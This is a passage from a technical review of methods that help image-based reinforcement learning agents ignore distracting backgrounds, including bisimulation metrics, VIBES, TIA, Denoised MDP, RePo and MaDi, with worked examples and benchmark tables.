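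Contrastive learning therefore helps an agent ignore the background when the two views have different backgrounds, as in Dr. G, or when other losses tie the encoding to rewards or actions, as in CoRe. Rewards provide little to learn from when they are rare. Losses based on actions lead the encoder to focus on the agent's own body. In the moving-dot experiments of 2022, inverse dynamics was robust to every kind of noise, but it did not encode other dots that the agent did not control.

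## Does grouping states by their consequences filter out distractors?

In contrastive learning, researchers choose which images belong together. Bisimulation replaces that choice with a rule that two images should have the same encoding if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, whatever they look like. Under this rule, a dark and a bright image of the same stride should have the same encoding. The target in the reacher task stays in the encoding because it determines the reward.

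### The relation and the metric

A bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Two states s_i and s_j can share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s_i, a) = R(s_j, a)

P(G | s_i, a) = P(G | s_j, a)

where R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group G. The definition is recursive, since the groups appear in their own membership test. More than one grouping can pass. Putting every state in a group of its own always passes, but it filters out nothing. The useful grouping is the coarsest one, which merges as many states as the two conditions allow. In the exogenous block Markov decision process described earlier, it discards the noise, because the reward and the next task state depend only on the task part.

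The relation is all or nothing. A state with a reward of 0.900 and one with a reward of 0.901 can never share a group, however alike they are otherwise. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. The definition that Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) use in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* is

d(s_i, s_j) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s_i, a) − R(s_j, a)| + c · W₁(P(· | s_i, a), P(· | s_j, a)) ]

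The first term compares immediate rewards. The second compares the distributions of next states by their Wasserstein distance W₁, also called the earth mover's distance. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability between states, and W₁ is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance d between the two states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much future differences count.

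Suppose that a robot is either upright, earning a reward of 1 at every step forever, or fallen, earning 0 forever, whatever it does. Each state can appear against a dark or a bright backdrop, which makes four images. Let c = 0.9, and start with every distance at 0. For the two images of the upright robot, the formula gives

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

and it gives 0 again on every later pass, even if the backdrop switches at random, because moving probability between the two images costs nothing. For an upright and a fallen robot, the first pass gives

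0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The second gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and the third 0.271. The distance approaches 1, where it stops changing because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The final distance is therefore 0 between images that differ only in backdrop and 1 between any upright image and any fallen one. Comparing pixels could easily reverse that order, because a new backdrop changes far more of the picture than a fall does.

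The maximum over actions is impractical to compute when an action is a list of continuous numbers, as it is for the walker. In 2020, Castro proposed a version that drops the maximum and uses the average rewards and next-state probabilities under the agent's current policy. The deep learning methods below all build on this version or a similar one.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang and colleagues turned the metric into a training loss for an encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), adds three steps to soft actor-critic:

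1. Draw a batch of 128 experiences from the replay buffer, shuffle a copy of it, and pair each experience with the one now in the same place.
2. Encode both images of each pair, and let a learned dynamics model predict the next encoding from the current one and the recorded action. Each prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the distance between the two encodings matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the two predictions.

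With z for an encoding and r for a reward, the loss for one pair is

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂ )²

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the entries. DBC uses the Wasserstein distance W₂ instead of W₁ because it has a simple formula for normal distributions. If the model predicts each entry separately, it is

W₂ = √( ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖² )

Suppose two states have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and their predicted means are 0.3 apart and their spreads 0.4 apart. Then W₂ is 0.5, and with γ = 0.99 the target distance is 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.695. If the states' encodings are only 0.4 apart, the update pushes them further apart. The critic's error also trains the encoder.

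The two-view method of Dupuis and colleagues needs matched pairs of images that show the same posture against two backgrounds. DBC works without such pairs, so it has to use rewards and predictions to identify which images are equivalent.

The theory gives a reason to want such an encoding. If c is at least as large as the discount factor γ, the best achievable discounted returns from two states, V*, differ by at most

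|V*(s_i) − V*(s_j)| ≤ d(s_i, s_j) / (1 − c)

In the example of the upright and fallen robots, with γ = c = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 0 and the bound is 1 / 0.1 = 10, so it is exact. A second bound covers an agent that treats all states within a distance ε as one. Its value estimates are off by at most

2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

This bound is far looser. With γ = c = 0.99, it multiplies ε by 20,000. Merging states 0.01 apart then allows an error of 200, even though the discounted return cannot exceed 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. Any error in the learned distances enters the bound in the same way as ε, so the theorem supports the exact metric much better than it supports a neural network's approximation of it.

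### Videos and a highway

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control tasks, using the original backgrounds, coloured circles drifting in straight lines, and natural videos. They ran each method ten times. With the original backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. With the circles, DBC held steady while the others began to fall behind, and with the videos it did much better than methods that used reconstruction or contrastive prediction. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't list final scores. The comparison left out plain soft actor-critic, and this omission later proved important.

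Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with circles still ignored the background when tested zero-shot on the natural videos. The encoder also transferred between tasks. The researchers trained it on walking, froze it, and used it to train new agents to stand and to run. They expect such transfer only when the new reward depends on the same features as the old one. An encoder trained on walking, for example, would discard information about objects that a later task required the robot to pick up.

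The driving test used CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. The agent drove along a figure-of-eight highway among 20 other vehicles for up to 1,000 steps. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view in which clouds, shadows and the position of the sun were irrelevant. The agent was rewarded for progress along the road and penalized for collisions and steering. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. DeepMDP, from 2019, trains its encoder to predict the reward and the encoding of the next state, but does not compare pairs of states.

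| Agent | Successful episodes | Distance (m) | Crash intensity | Average steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12% | 123 | 4,604 | 16.6% |
| DeepMDP | 17% | 107 | 1,958 | 10.4% |
| DBC | 24% | 179 | 2,673 | 7.3% |

DBC drove 45% further than SAC, which came second on distance, but it crashed harder than DeepMDP and failed in three-quarters of its episodes. The researchers trained each agent only three times. The distractors were present throughout training, so this was not a zero-shot test.

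### Distances that vanish, grow or mislead

The metric takes its scale from the rewards. If c_R is the weight on the difference in reward and c_T the weight on the next states, no two states can be further apart than

c_R / (1 − c_T) × the largest difference in reward

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, credit this bound to Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) and point out that it can force every distance to 0 when rewards are sparse. For example, a robot arm that earns reward only for finishing its task receives zero reward at every step until its first success. Until then, an encoder that gives all images the same vector satisfies the loss perfectly, even though it ignores the arm as well as the background.

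Distances can also grow without limit. DBC's target includes a distance between the model's own predictions, so errors in that distance carry over into later targets. If the model overstates every distance by 2% and the discount factor is 0.99, each round of updates multiplies future distances by 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01 instead of 0.99, so they never converge.

The released code may make this worse. According to Luo and colleagues, it squares and halves small differences between current encodings but not between predicted ones. If two images' encodings differ by 0.1 in every entry, both now and at the next step, the current distance averages 0.005 per entry and the predicted distance averages 0.1. The update then pushes the images apart even if their rewards are identical. Freed and colleagues object to a different mismatch in the published formula, which adds up absolute differences for current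 encodings but uses straight-line distance for predictions. With 50 entries, the first measure can be seven times the second.

The loss is also biased because it compares two recorded rewards, whereas the policy-based metric compares average rewards. Suppose that in one posture the agent is equally likely to step, for a reward of 0.9, or hold still, for 0.3. Two images of that posture have the same average reward, 0.6, so the true gap is 0. But their recorded rewards will differ by 0.6 half the time, so the average measured gap is 0.3. Many of the recorded rewards also come from policies the agent no longer follows.

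Even a perfect estimate of the policy-based metric may fail to remove the background, because the policy may respond to the background. The walker in the first section stepped with probability 0.95 in front of a dark backdrop and 0.25 in front of a bright one. Its average rewards were 0.87 and 0.45, so the metric assigns a nonzero distance between two images of the same posture. An encoder that matches those distances has to preserve information about the backdrop. Luo and colleagues show that the metric is guaranteed to filter out the noise if the policy ignores it, but the metric was supposed to help produce such a policy. An optimal policy is not enough, because it may use the background to choose between equally good actions whose rewards arrive at different times.

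### Four repairs

To prevent runaway distances, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limited the length of the encodings, using the known range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99, no two states can be more than 100 apart, so no encoding has to be longer than 50. They also added an inverse-dynamics loss and extra rewards for exploration, which still provide a signal when the task's own rewards are sparse.

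RAP, a 2022 method by Chen and Pan, corrects the sampling bias by estimating the reward's variance in each state and subtracting it. In the example of the posture with two possible rewards, the average squared gap is 0.18 and each reward has a variance of 0.09. The corrected gap is √(0.18 − 0.09 − 0.09) = 0, which is the true value.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view of that gap. They consider two states in which the agent earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but by different actions. The policy-based metric gives these states a distance of 0, although the agent behaves differently in each. Their revised metric averages the absolute differences between individual rewards, which gives a distance of about 0.59 with γ = 0.9. They also define the metric on state-action pairs and learn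 the weight c during training instead of fixing it.

The revision makes the metric better at telling states apart, which can work against filtering. If the agent acts at random, the revised formula gives a positive distance even between a state and itself, and therefore between two images of the same posture. The problem fades as the policy becomes more predictable.

The tests in that paper had no added distractors. Zhang and colleagues attached two older metrics, MICo and SimSR, to DrQ-v2 and ran them three times on each of nine DeepMind Control tasks. Each original metric scored below plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks. The average score across tasks was 401 for plain DrQ-v2, 298 with MICo and 311 with SimSR. With the revision, the averages rose to 527 for MICo and 513 for SimSR. The revised loss helps an agent learn from images, but these results don't show whether it helps the agent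 ignore distractors.

Liang and colleagues addressed sparse rewards by replacing the recorded rewards with samples from a learned predictor. The predictor outputs a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ cannot fall below a set minimum. Two samples with the same mean differ on average by 2σ/√π, or about 0.11 for σ = 0.1, so distances stay above 0 even if the agent has never earned a reward. This prevents the collapse, but the added distance applies to every pair of images, including two that differ only in background, so it does not determine which images should be far apart. That depends on the predicted means, which the researchers train on rewards summed over several steps.

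Their full method also gives the agent a bonus, based on the metric, for reaching unfamiliar states. On six simulated robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, with three runs per task, it had the highest success rates, including 87.9% for pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% for pushing one back. In a separate comparison without the bonus, predicted rewards still did better than recorded ones on most of the three tasks. The researchers did not test the trained agents with new scenery.

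### A large test of five methods

Luo and colleagues suspected that gains credited to the metric came from other parts of these methods. DBC, for example, also trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next encoding, as DeepMDP does. They compared five metric methods (DBC, DBC with limited encodings, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise. In 230 of these, the agents received lists of positions and speeds mixed with random numbers, and in the other 140 they received images.

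DBC did worst overall. RAP did best on most of the image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, were also highly competitive. Greyscale videos, the standard test in this line of work since DBC, were only slightly harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background, so a method can score well on them without learning to filter anything. Coloured videos were much harder when the test videos were new.

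Random noise in every pixel was the hardest background. But in Zhang, Wu and Pineau's 2018 Atari experiments, video lowered performance more than noise did. Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference between the games and the control tasks may explain the conflicting results.

Returns do not show whether an encoder has removed the noise, so the researchers also measured this directly. For each image, they compared its encoding with those of images that had the same task state but different noise, and with those of images drawn at random. If Pos is the average distance in the first case and Neg the average distance in the second, the denoising factor is

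DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

With Pos = 0.2 and Neg = 0.8, the factor is 0.6. A perfect encoder scores 1. A score of 0 means that changing only the noise moves the encoding as much as switching to a random image.

The factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so encoders can be compared fairly only if they learn from the same behaviour. In the isolated test, a SAC agent with its own encoder collected the data, and a second encoder learned from the metric loss alone without affecting the agent. This second encoder removed some of the noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next encoding. Adding a metric loss to that prediction loss generally did not improve the result.

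The isolated test covered six tasks, all with numerical input, where the noise occupies separate entries in a list. In an image, the noise lies behind and around the robot, so the finding that a metric adds little is less certain for pixel input.

On the same six tasks, adding layer normalization to the network mattered more than the choice of metric. Layer normalization rescales each encoding so that its entries have a standard average and spread. The table gives average returns calculated from the paper's results for each task.

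| Method | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with limited encodings | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Limiting the encodings more than doubled DBC's return, which supports the 2021 repair. But adding normalization moved DeepMDP, which uses no metric, from second-worst to best. SimSR gained nothing from added normalization because it already normalizes its encodings, but its returns dropped sharply when the researchers removed its self-prediction loss. A 2021 comparison that Luo and colleagues cite also found that predicting rewards and the next encoding beat DBC on images with distractors.

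### VIBES: sufficiency instead of distance

In 2026, Freed and colleagues targeted the relation directly instead of using distances. Their method, VIBES, replaces the image reconstruction in a Dreamer-style world model with two requirements. The encoding must predict both the reward (reward sufficiency) and the next encoding (dynamics sufficiency) as well as the agent's whole history does.

The researchers check the second requirement with an extra network, the adversary. The dynamics model predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and action, while the adversary makes the same prediction from all the images and actions so far. With z for an encoding, p for the model's probabilities and q for the adversary's, VIBES maximizes

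Σ_t [ log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t) ]

In the ball-in-cup task, suppose the encoding contains the ball's position but not its speed. The dynamics model cannot predict the ball's next position, but the adversary can because it has the earlier frames. If the adversary assigns a probability density of 8 to the encoding that follows and the dynamics model assigns 2, the first two terms sum to ln(2/8) ≈ −1.39. Adding the ball's speed to the encoding removes this penalty. The adversary is trained at the same time to improve its predictions, and it learns faster than the encoder so that they stay close to the best possible.

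Freed and colleagues proved that with an ideal adversary the objective equals

C − Δ − M

where C is a constant, Δ is the information that the history holds about the reward and the next encoding beyond what the current encoding holds, and M measures how poorly the reward and dynamics models fit. If an encoder can bring both Δ and M to zero, the best solution groups histories by a bisimulation relation.

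But the proof does not guarantee a coarse relation. An encoding that records the exact video frame passes both tests, since the current frame predicts the next one. So does an encoding that preserves the whole history, which puts every history in its own group. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute the removal of distractors to a bottleneck instead. Each encoding is a unit vector with 50 entries, and the network adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. The noise makes encodings that are too close together hard to distinguish, so recording the background leaves less capacity for information about the robot.

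This noise also makes perfect sufficiency impossible, because any encoding could in principle have come from any history. VIBES can therefore only approach the ideal that the bisimulation theorem describes.

How strongly the bottleneck presses is unclear. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, such a vector can carry up to

50/2 × log₂(1 + 0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 190 bits

per step, where 0.02 is the average squared entry and 0.0001 the variance of the noise. Identifying one frame among four 80-frame videos, together with the direction of play, takes fewer than ten. There is plenty of room for the video, at least in theory. The dynamics model may apply pressure of its own. It has only about 300,000 parameters and must predict everything in the encoding, so including a video that it cannot predict would increase M. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not formalize the pressure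 to discard distractors.

### What the encodings contain

The researchers therefore examined the encodings. For the reacher task, they rendered ten movement sequences over each of ten videos. On a two-dimensional map of the encodings, the points shifted when the movement changed but barely moved when the video changed. Some of an image's nearest neighbours showed the arm and target rotated together around the centre. The same actions succeed in both cases, so the encoder had merged states even though the true positions of the arm and target differed.

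They then measured the effect on two robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap. Each episode had one of 88 indoor scenes as a fixed background. For each of 5,000 frames per training run, they found the five most similar encodings from other episodes and counted how many came from frames with the same scene behind the arm.

| Method | Lifting a cube | Turning a tap |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 8.0% | 5.6% |
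| DreamerV3 | 40.9% | 41.0% |
| No dependence on the scene | about 1.1% | about 1.1% |

DreamerV3 must reconstruct the scene, and its encodings cluster by scene. VIBES removes most but not all of this dependence. Its neighbouring encodings still share a scene about seven times as often as chance on the first task and five times as often on the second. Training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so these figures don't measure how VIBES would encode a new one.

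VIBES's cleaner encoding did not produce a higher return than the large version of DreamerV3, which scored slightly higher on both tasks, though neither difference was statistically significant. The large DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters, and Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES can perform well with fewer because it does not use them to encode the background. An agent with enough capacity can apparently encode the background and still act well, at least when the background is still and familiar.

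### How much the adversary adds

In the easy dynamic setting of Stone and colleagues' suite, the researchers also tested VIBES without the adversary and with image reconstruction in its place. Each result comes from five training runs.

| Task | Reconstruction | No adversary | VIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 144 | 593 | 844 |
| Cart and pole | 543 | 658 | 696 |
| Cheetah | 469 | 436 | 489 |
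| Finger | 347 | 469 | 670 |
| Reacher | 360 | 925 | 930 |
| Walker | 639 | 556 | 574 |
| Average | 417 | 606 | 701 |

VIBES scores 284 points higher than reconstruction, and 189 of those points remain when the adversary is removed. This simpler version predicts rewards and its own next encoding, and keeps its encodings at a fixed length. Nearly the same features made DeepMDP so strong in the tests of Luo and colleagues. Most of the improvement is therefore consistent with the sceptical findings of 2025 that self-prediction and normalization produce much of the benefit researchers had credited to bisimulation.

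The adversary still adds 95 points on average, more than the metric losses added in the isolated test. The average gain across the six tasks is statistically significant, but the individual gains are significant only on ball in cup and cheetah. On the tap-turning task, two of six runs without the adversary failed to learn at all, and the average return was 365, compared with 757 with the adversary.

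Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter least when the physics is deterministic and every image reveals the full task state, because its term then becomes a constant. In the isolated test, the input always contained the task state, mixed with noise, so a small benefit there doesn't rule out a larger one when a moving background hides a limb. But nobody has yet run the two approaches on the same test. VIBES has no published denoising factor, and its paper compares it with DBC, which averages 68, but not with DeepMDP.

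## Can an agent be made to separate the relevant pixels from the rest?

Bisimulation methods never mark any part of the image as background, but other methods try to divide the image, or the agent's internal representation of it, into relevant and irrelevant parts. Much of this work starts from Dreamer, whose world model learns partly by reconstructing each image from its encoding.

### Why redrawing the image favours the background

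Dreamer's reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors of all the pixels and gives each pixel equal weight. Suppose that the walker covers 5% of the frame, a video covers the rest, and each pixel that the model fails to draw has an average squared error of 0.04. A model that draws the video perfectly but leaves out the walker has an average loss of

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

A model that draws the walker perfectly but leaves out the video has an average loss of

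0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038

The second model is far more useful for control, but its loss is 19 times as high. Cutting the background error by about 5% lowers the loss as much as drawing the entire walker. A plain sky doesn't cause this problem, because the network that redraws the image can learn to draw the same sky every time without information from the encoding.

In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer at half, normal and double size on the cheetah task, with either a plain or a video background. Size barely affected the return when the background was plain. With the video background, all three versions did much worse, though the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. Since the task hadn't changed, they concluded that the background was using up most of the model's capacity.

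Predicting only the reward can instead discard information the agent needs. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require knowing the position of every limb.

### Two models for one image

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps the reconstruction loss but uses a separate model for the background. Two world models receive the same images and actions. The task model learns to predict the reward. A small network is trained to predict the reward from the distractor model's internal state, while the distractor model is trained to make that prediction fail.

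The two models redraw the image together. Each produces a full picture, ô⁺ for the task model and ô⁻ for the distractor model, and a learned mask M blends them pixel by pixel:

ô = M · ô⁺ + (1 − M) · ô⁻

Each pixel of the combined image is the task model's output weighted by M plus the distractor model's output weighted by 1 − M. If M is 0.9 at a pixel where the task model outputs 0.3 and the distractor model outputs 0.8, the result is 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35. The task model doesn't have to produce the video because the distractor model can produce it. The policy uses only the task model.

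This separation can fail. If the distractor model learns nothing, the task model has to reconstruct the whole image, and TIA reduces to Dreamer. Fu and colleagues therefore also train the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image alone. If that extra loss is too strong, the distractor model also models the robot, and the policy loses information it needs. The risk is greatest early in training, when a random policy earns too little reward to show which features matter. The researchers had to choose the loss weights separately for different DeepMind Control tasks, although one setting worked for all six Atari games they tried.

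TIA did better than Dreamer, DBC and DeepMDP when greyscale driving videos played behind a cheetah, a walker and a one-legged hopper. A network trained to predict the reward from the distractor model's state did about as badly as always predicting the average, so the separation from reward had worked. TIA also transferred to new videos after training on other videos, but it did worse when it had trained only on random noise.

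In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) later tested TIA with colour videos and found that it did poorly on many tasks. They report that one of TIA's two models can end up capturing everything, even with the best settings.

### Four kinds of information

A mask that blends two pictures cannot represent a shaking camera, which moves the robot and the background together. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, therefore divided the model's internal state without assigning each pixel to one part. They sort information by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

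- The curtain is controllable and affects the reward.
- A bird that the movement scares away is controllable but irrelevant.
- The weather affects the reward but is uncontrollable.
- A distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant.

Opening the curtain is the best action regardless of the bird, the weather or the plane, so a model used to choose actions needs to represent only the curtain.

Their world model has up to three parts. Part x responds to the agent's actions. Part y changes by itself and never affects x. Part z can depend on everything else but affects neither the reward nor the other parts. The total reward is a sum:

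r = r_x + r_y

The agent cannot change y, so r_y, the part of the reward that depends on y, contributes the same amount to the expected return under every policy. The agent can therefore ignore y when choosing actions.

This argument depends on the reward being a sum. Suppose a car earns 1 for crossing on a green light, −1 for crossing on red and 0 for waiting. The car should then cross on green and wait on red. If the light only added something to the reward, it would add the same amount whether the car crossed or waited, so it could not change which was better. The light therefore has to be in x, even though the car cannot control it.

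Many divisions fit the same data, including one that puts everything in x. To keep x small, the training loss charges more for information stored there:

L = L_recon + α · (K_x + β · K_y + β · K_z)

L_recon covers errors in redrawing the image and predicting the reward. Each K measures how far the new image shifts that part of the state from what the model had predicted, α sets the overall weight of the K terms, and β is at most 1. If β = 0.25, information that adds 10 units to the penalty in x adds only 2.5 in y, so the video tends to move to y. The walker stays in x because the model for y doesn't receive the agent's actions and would predict the walker's movements badly. Including z lengthened training and sometimes lowered the returns, and Wang and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments.

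One test used a simulated robot arm at a desk with a large television playing videos. Pressing a button shifted the picture towards green, and the reward depended on how green it was. The same pixels carried both the relevant colour and the irrelevant video content, so no mask over the image could separate them. Denoised MDP recorded the colour in its latent variable x and treated the video content, the shaking camera and the flickering lights as noise, while TIA's distractor model captured nothing.

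The researchers also averaged returns over the cheetah, walker and reacher tasks, with five training runs for each.

| Conditions | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 849 | 770 | 417 |
| Video | 598 | 228 | 407 | 478 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 354 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 152 | 390 |

In the noisy-sensor condition, the brightness of a patch of background also affects the reward. TIA has no suitable place for this information, because its distractor model must not predict the reward. With the shaking camera, Denoised MDP's remaining return falls by more than half, and CURL does best. As Wang and colleagues point out, CURL's random crops resemble the shaking, so it has in effect been trained for this condition. Returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100.

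*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two distinctions to a world model already trained on video. It leaves the model's image encoder unchanged and learns a second encoding with four groups of numbers. Only the two controllable groups receive the actions, and only the two reward-relevant groups predict the reward. On clean tasks, the method scored 14% higher than the original world model. In the researchers' analysis, it also separated a change of background from the reward-relevant groups.

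### Removing the reconstruction

In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) stopped reconstructing the image. They note that simply deleting the reconstruction loss from Dreamer gives poor results, so they replaced it with a limit on how much information the encoding can take from each image.

At each step, the world model first predicts the next encoding from the previous encoding and the action. It then corrects the prediction using the new image. RePo minimizes

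−log p(r | z) + β · KL

where the first term penalizes poor reward predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the corrected distribution of encodings is from the predicted one. Training adjusts β to hold KL near a chosen limit.

If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the KL for one entry of the encoding is the squared difference between their means divided by 0.18. If the entry records the brightness of a television, and a cut to a new scene makes it 0.8 instead of the predicted 0.2, the KL is 0.36 / 0.18 = 2. If it records the position of an arm, predicted as 0.50 and corrected to 0.53, the KL is only 0.005, so the encoding incurs a much smaller penalty for recording the arm than for recording the television.

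As with contrastive prediction, this does not stop the encoder from recording a still picture or a looping video, because the model can predict both. But recording them does little to improve reward prediction, whereas it does lower a reconstruction loss.

RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, TIA and Denoised MDP on six DeepMind Control tasks with video backgrounds. After training RePo, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the images from RePo's encodings. This network recovered the robot but little of the background.

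RePo was also tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random YouTube videos. After 15,000 steps of training in the room, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none.

The televisions were present during training, and RePo can fail on backgrounds that were not. Zhu and colleagues describe its encodings as resilient but not invariant. When they moved agents from plain backgrounds to videos, they retrained the encoder without rewards, using ten pairs of matching recordings from the two settings. The agents recovered nearly all their performance within 50,000 steps on three tasks, but this experiment tested adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer.

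*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes HRSSM, a method that hides random blocks of the training video, each covering a patch of the image over several frames. The encoder learns to produce nearly the same encoding from the incomplete video as a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the complete one. This is called "masking", but the blocks don't follow the outline of the background.

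Sun and colleagues proved that hiding only irrelevant parts of the state leaves the best policy unchanged, but random blocks also hide parts of the robot. They added a bisimulation loss to preserve information about rewards and movement. That loss is also insufficient alone, because it depends on a learned dynamics model that may be wrong. According to Freed and colleagues, the combination rests on the empirical expectation that each method compensates for the other's weaknesses.

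On the cube-lifting and tap-turning tasks, again with indoor scenes as backgrounds, HRSSM scored 284 and 278 after 100,000 training steps. TIA scored 274 and 47, and RePo scored 83 and 92. RePo's low scores are surprising, since Zhu and colleagues reported that it mastered both tasks. The short training may explain part of the difference.

### Redrawing only the relevant pixels

For many robot tasks, a person can easily point out the relevant parts of the image, namely the robot and the objects it has to handle. Kim and colleagues use this knowledge in Segmentation Dreamer, a version of DreamerV3 that reconstructs only those parts. The input is still the full image, but the reconstruction target is a copy with everything else blacked out. In the earlier example, the 95% of the frame that showed a video is now a constant black in the target, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the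 walker.

A simulator can supply perfect masks. Where none were available, the researchers adapted a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects in ordinary pictures. They adapted it using one, five or ten correctly outlined example images, few enough for a person to outline by hand. The masks serve only as training targets, so the finished agent doesn't need the segmentation model.

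Segmentation models make mistakes, and the most harmful is leaving out something relevant. If the segmentation model misses the cheetah's leg in some frames, the leg is blacked out in the target, which trains the encoder to ignore it. Kim and colleagues therefore have the world model predict the mask too, and they skip the reconstruction error for any pixel that its mask includes but the segmentation model left out. The world model can often correct the segmentation model because it uses information from earlier frames, while the segmentation model processes each frame separately.

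The agents trained for a million steps with 100 colour driving videos and were tested on videos not used in training. The averages below are for agents whose segmentation model learned from a single example, and are calculated from the paper's results on six DeepMind Control tasks.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 674 |
| Masked images as input too | 578 |
| No skipping of doubtful pixels | 563 |
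| Errors in the predicted mask also train the world model | 366 |

Masking the input is worse because a segmentation error then hides part of the robot from the agent while it acts. The fall to 366 shows that learning to predict outlines can damage the encoding. The predicted masks lack the detail the agent needs to predict movement.

With perfect masks, the agent's returns with the videos were comparable to those of DreamerV3 trained on plain backgrounds, except on the cheetah task. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks when trained with the videos. Segmentation Dreamer was also the only method that learned to swing the pole up when there was no reward until the pole was upright. TIA and RePo have to learn what is relevant from the reward, which is hard when there is almost no reward. In a second set of tests, which used a robot arm, Segmentation Dreamer's advantage was greatest for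 small objects, such as a button on a coffee machine.

Much of this advantage comes from information the other methods did not receive. The approach suits tasks where someone can list the relevant objects in advance. Kim and colleagues warn that it scales poorly to driving, where almost anything could be an obstacle, and that the segmentation model may confuse a relevant object with a similar one in the background. The method also does not specifically address changes in the robot's own colour, since a red walker and a blue walker have different reconstruction targets.

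### Masks without a world model

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023), in *MaDi*, put a learned mask in front of an ordinary actor-critic agent. A network with three layers examines each frame and gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the image by these numbers before encoding it:

z = f(s · M(s))

where s is the image, M the mask network and f the encoder. At a mask value of 0.1, a video pixel that flickers between 0.2 and 1 reaches the encoder as a flicker between 0.02 and 0.1.

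The mask network learns from the critic's error, without labels for which pixels are relevant. The error rises if the mask hides something that the critic needs. If the background never changed, training wouldn't teach the mask network to ignore it, just as it wouldn't teach an encoder to, so MaDi trains on SVEA's mixture of clean images and images overlaid with photographs. Darkening the background then helps reduce the critic's error.

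Grooten and colleagues tested this reasoning by removing the photographs. The table gives average returns over six tasks on video_hard, where the video also replaces the floor.

| Agent | Photographs in training | Learned mask | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 175 |
| MaDi without photographs | No | Yes | 183 |
| SVEA | Yes | No | 481 |
| MaDi | Yes | Yes | 664 |

The mask barely helps without the photographs, but with them it raises the average return by 183 points. More than a third of that gain comes from the ball-in-cup task, where the return rises from 327 to 758. On the walking task, MaDi scores slightly below SVEA. When the video replaces only the sky, MaDi averages 863 and SVEA 845, so the mask matters most when the distraction is severe.

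The researchers then trained a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to move a camera on its tip towards a red dot on a monitor. The monitor showed a plain background during training and videos during the test. The agent learned by reinforcement learning on the physical robot, but it received the arm's joint angles and speeds as well as images, so it was not purely pixel-based. The table shows the average reward per step near the end of an episode, over five training runs.

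| Agent | Plain screen | Videos | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 23% |
| RAD | 1.32 | 0.24 | 18% |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 | 40% |
| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward both with and without videos, but videos reduced its reward by about the same percentage as SVEA's. Its lead with videos therefore reflects better overall performance rather than a smaller relative loss. All the agents moved the arm more slowly when a video was playing, and SAC and RAD rarely finished the task.

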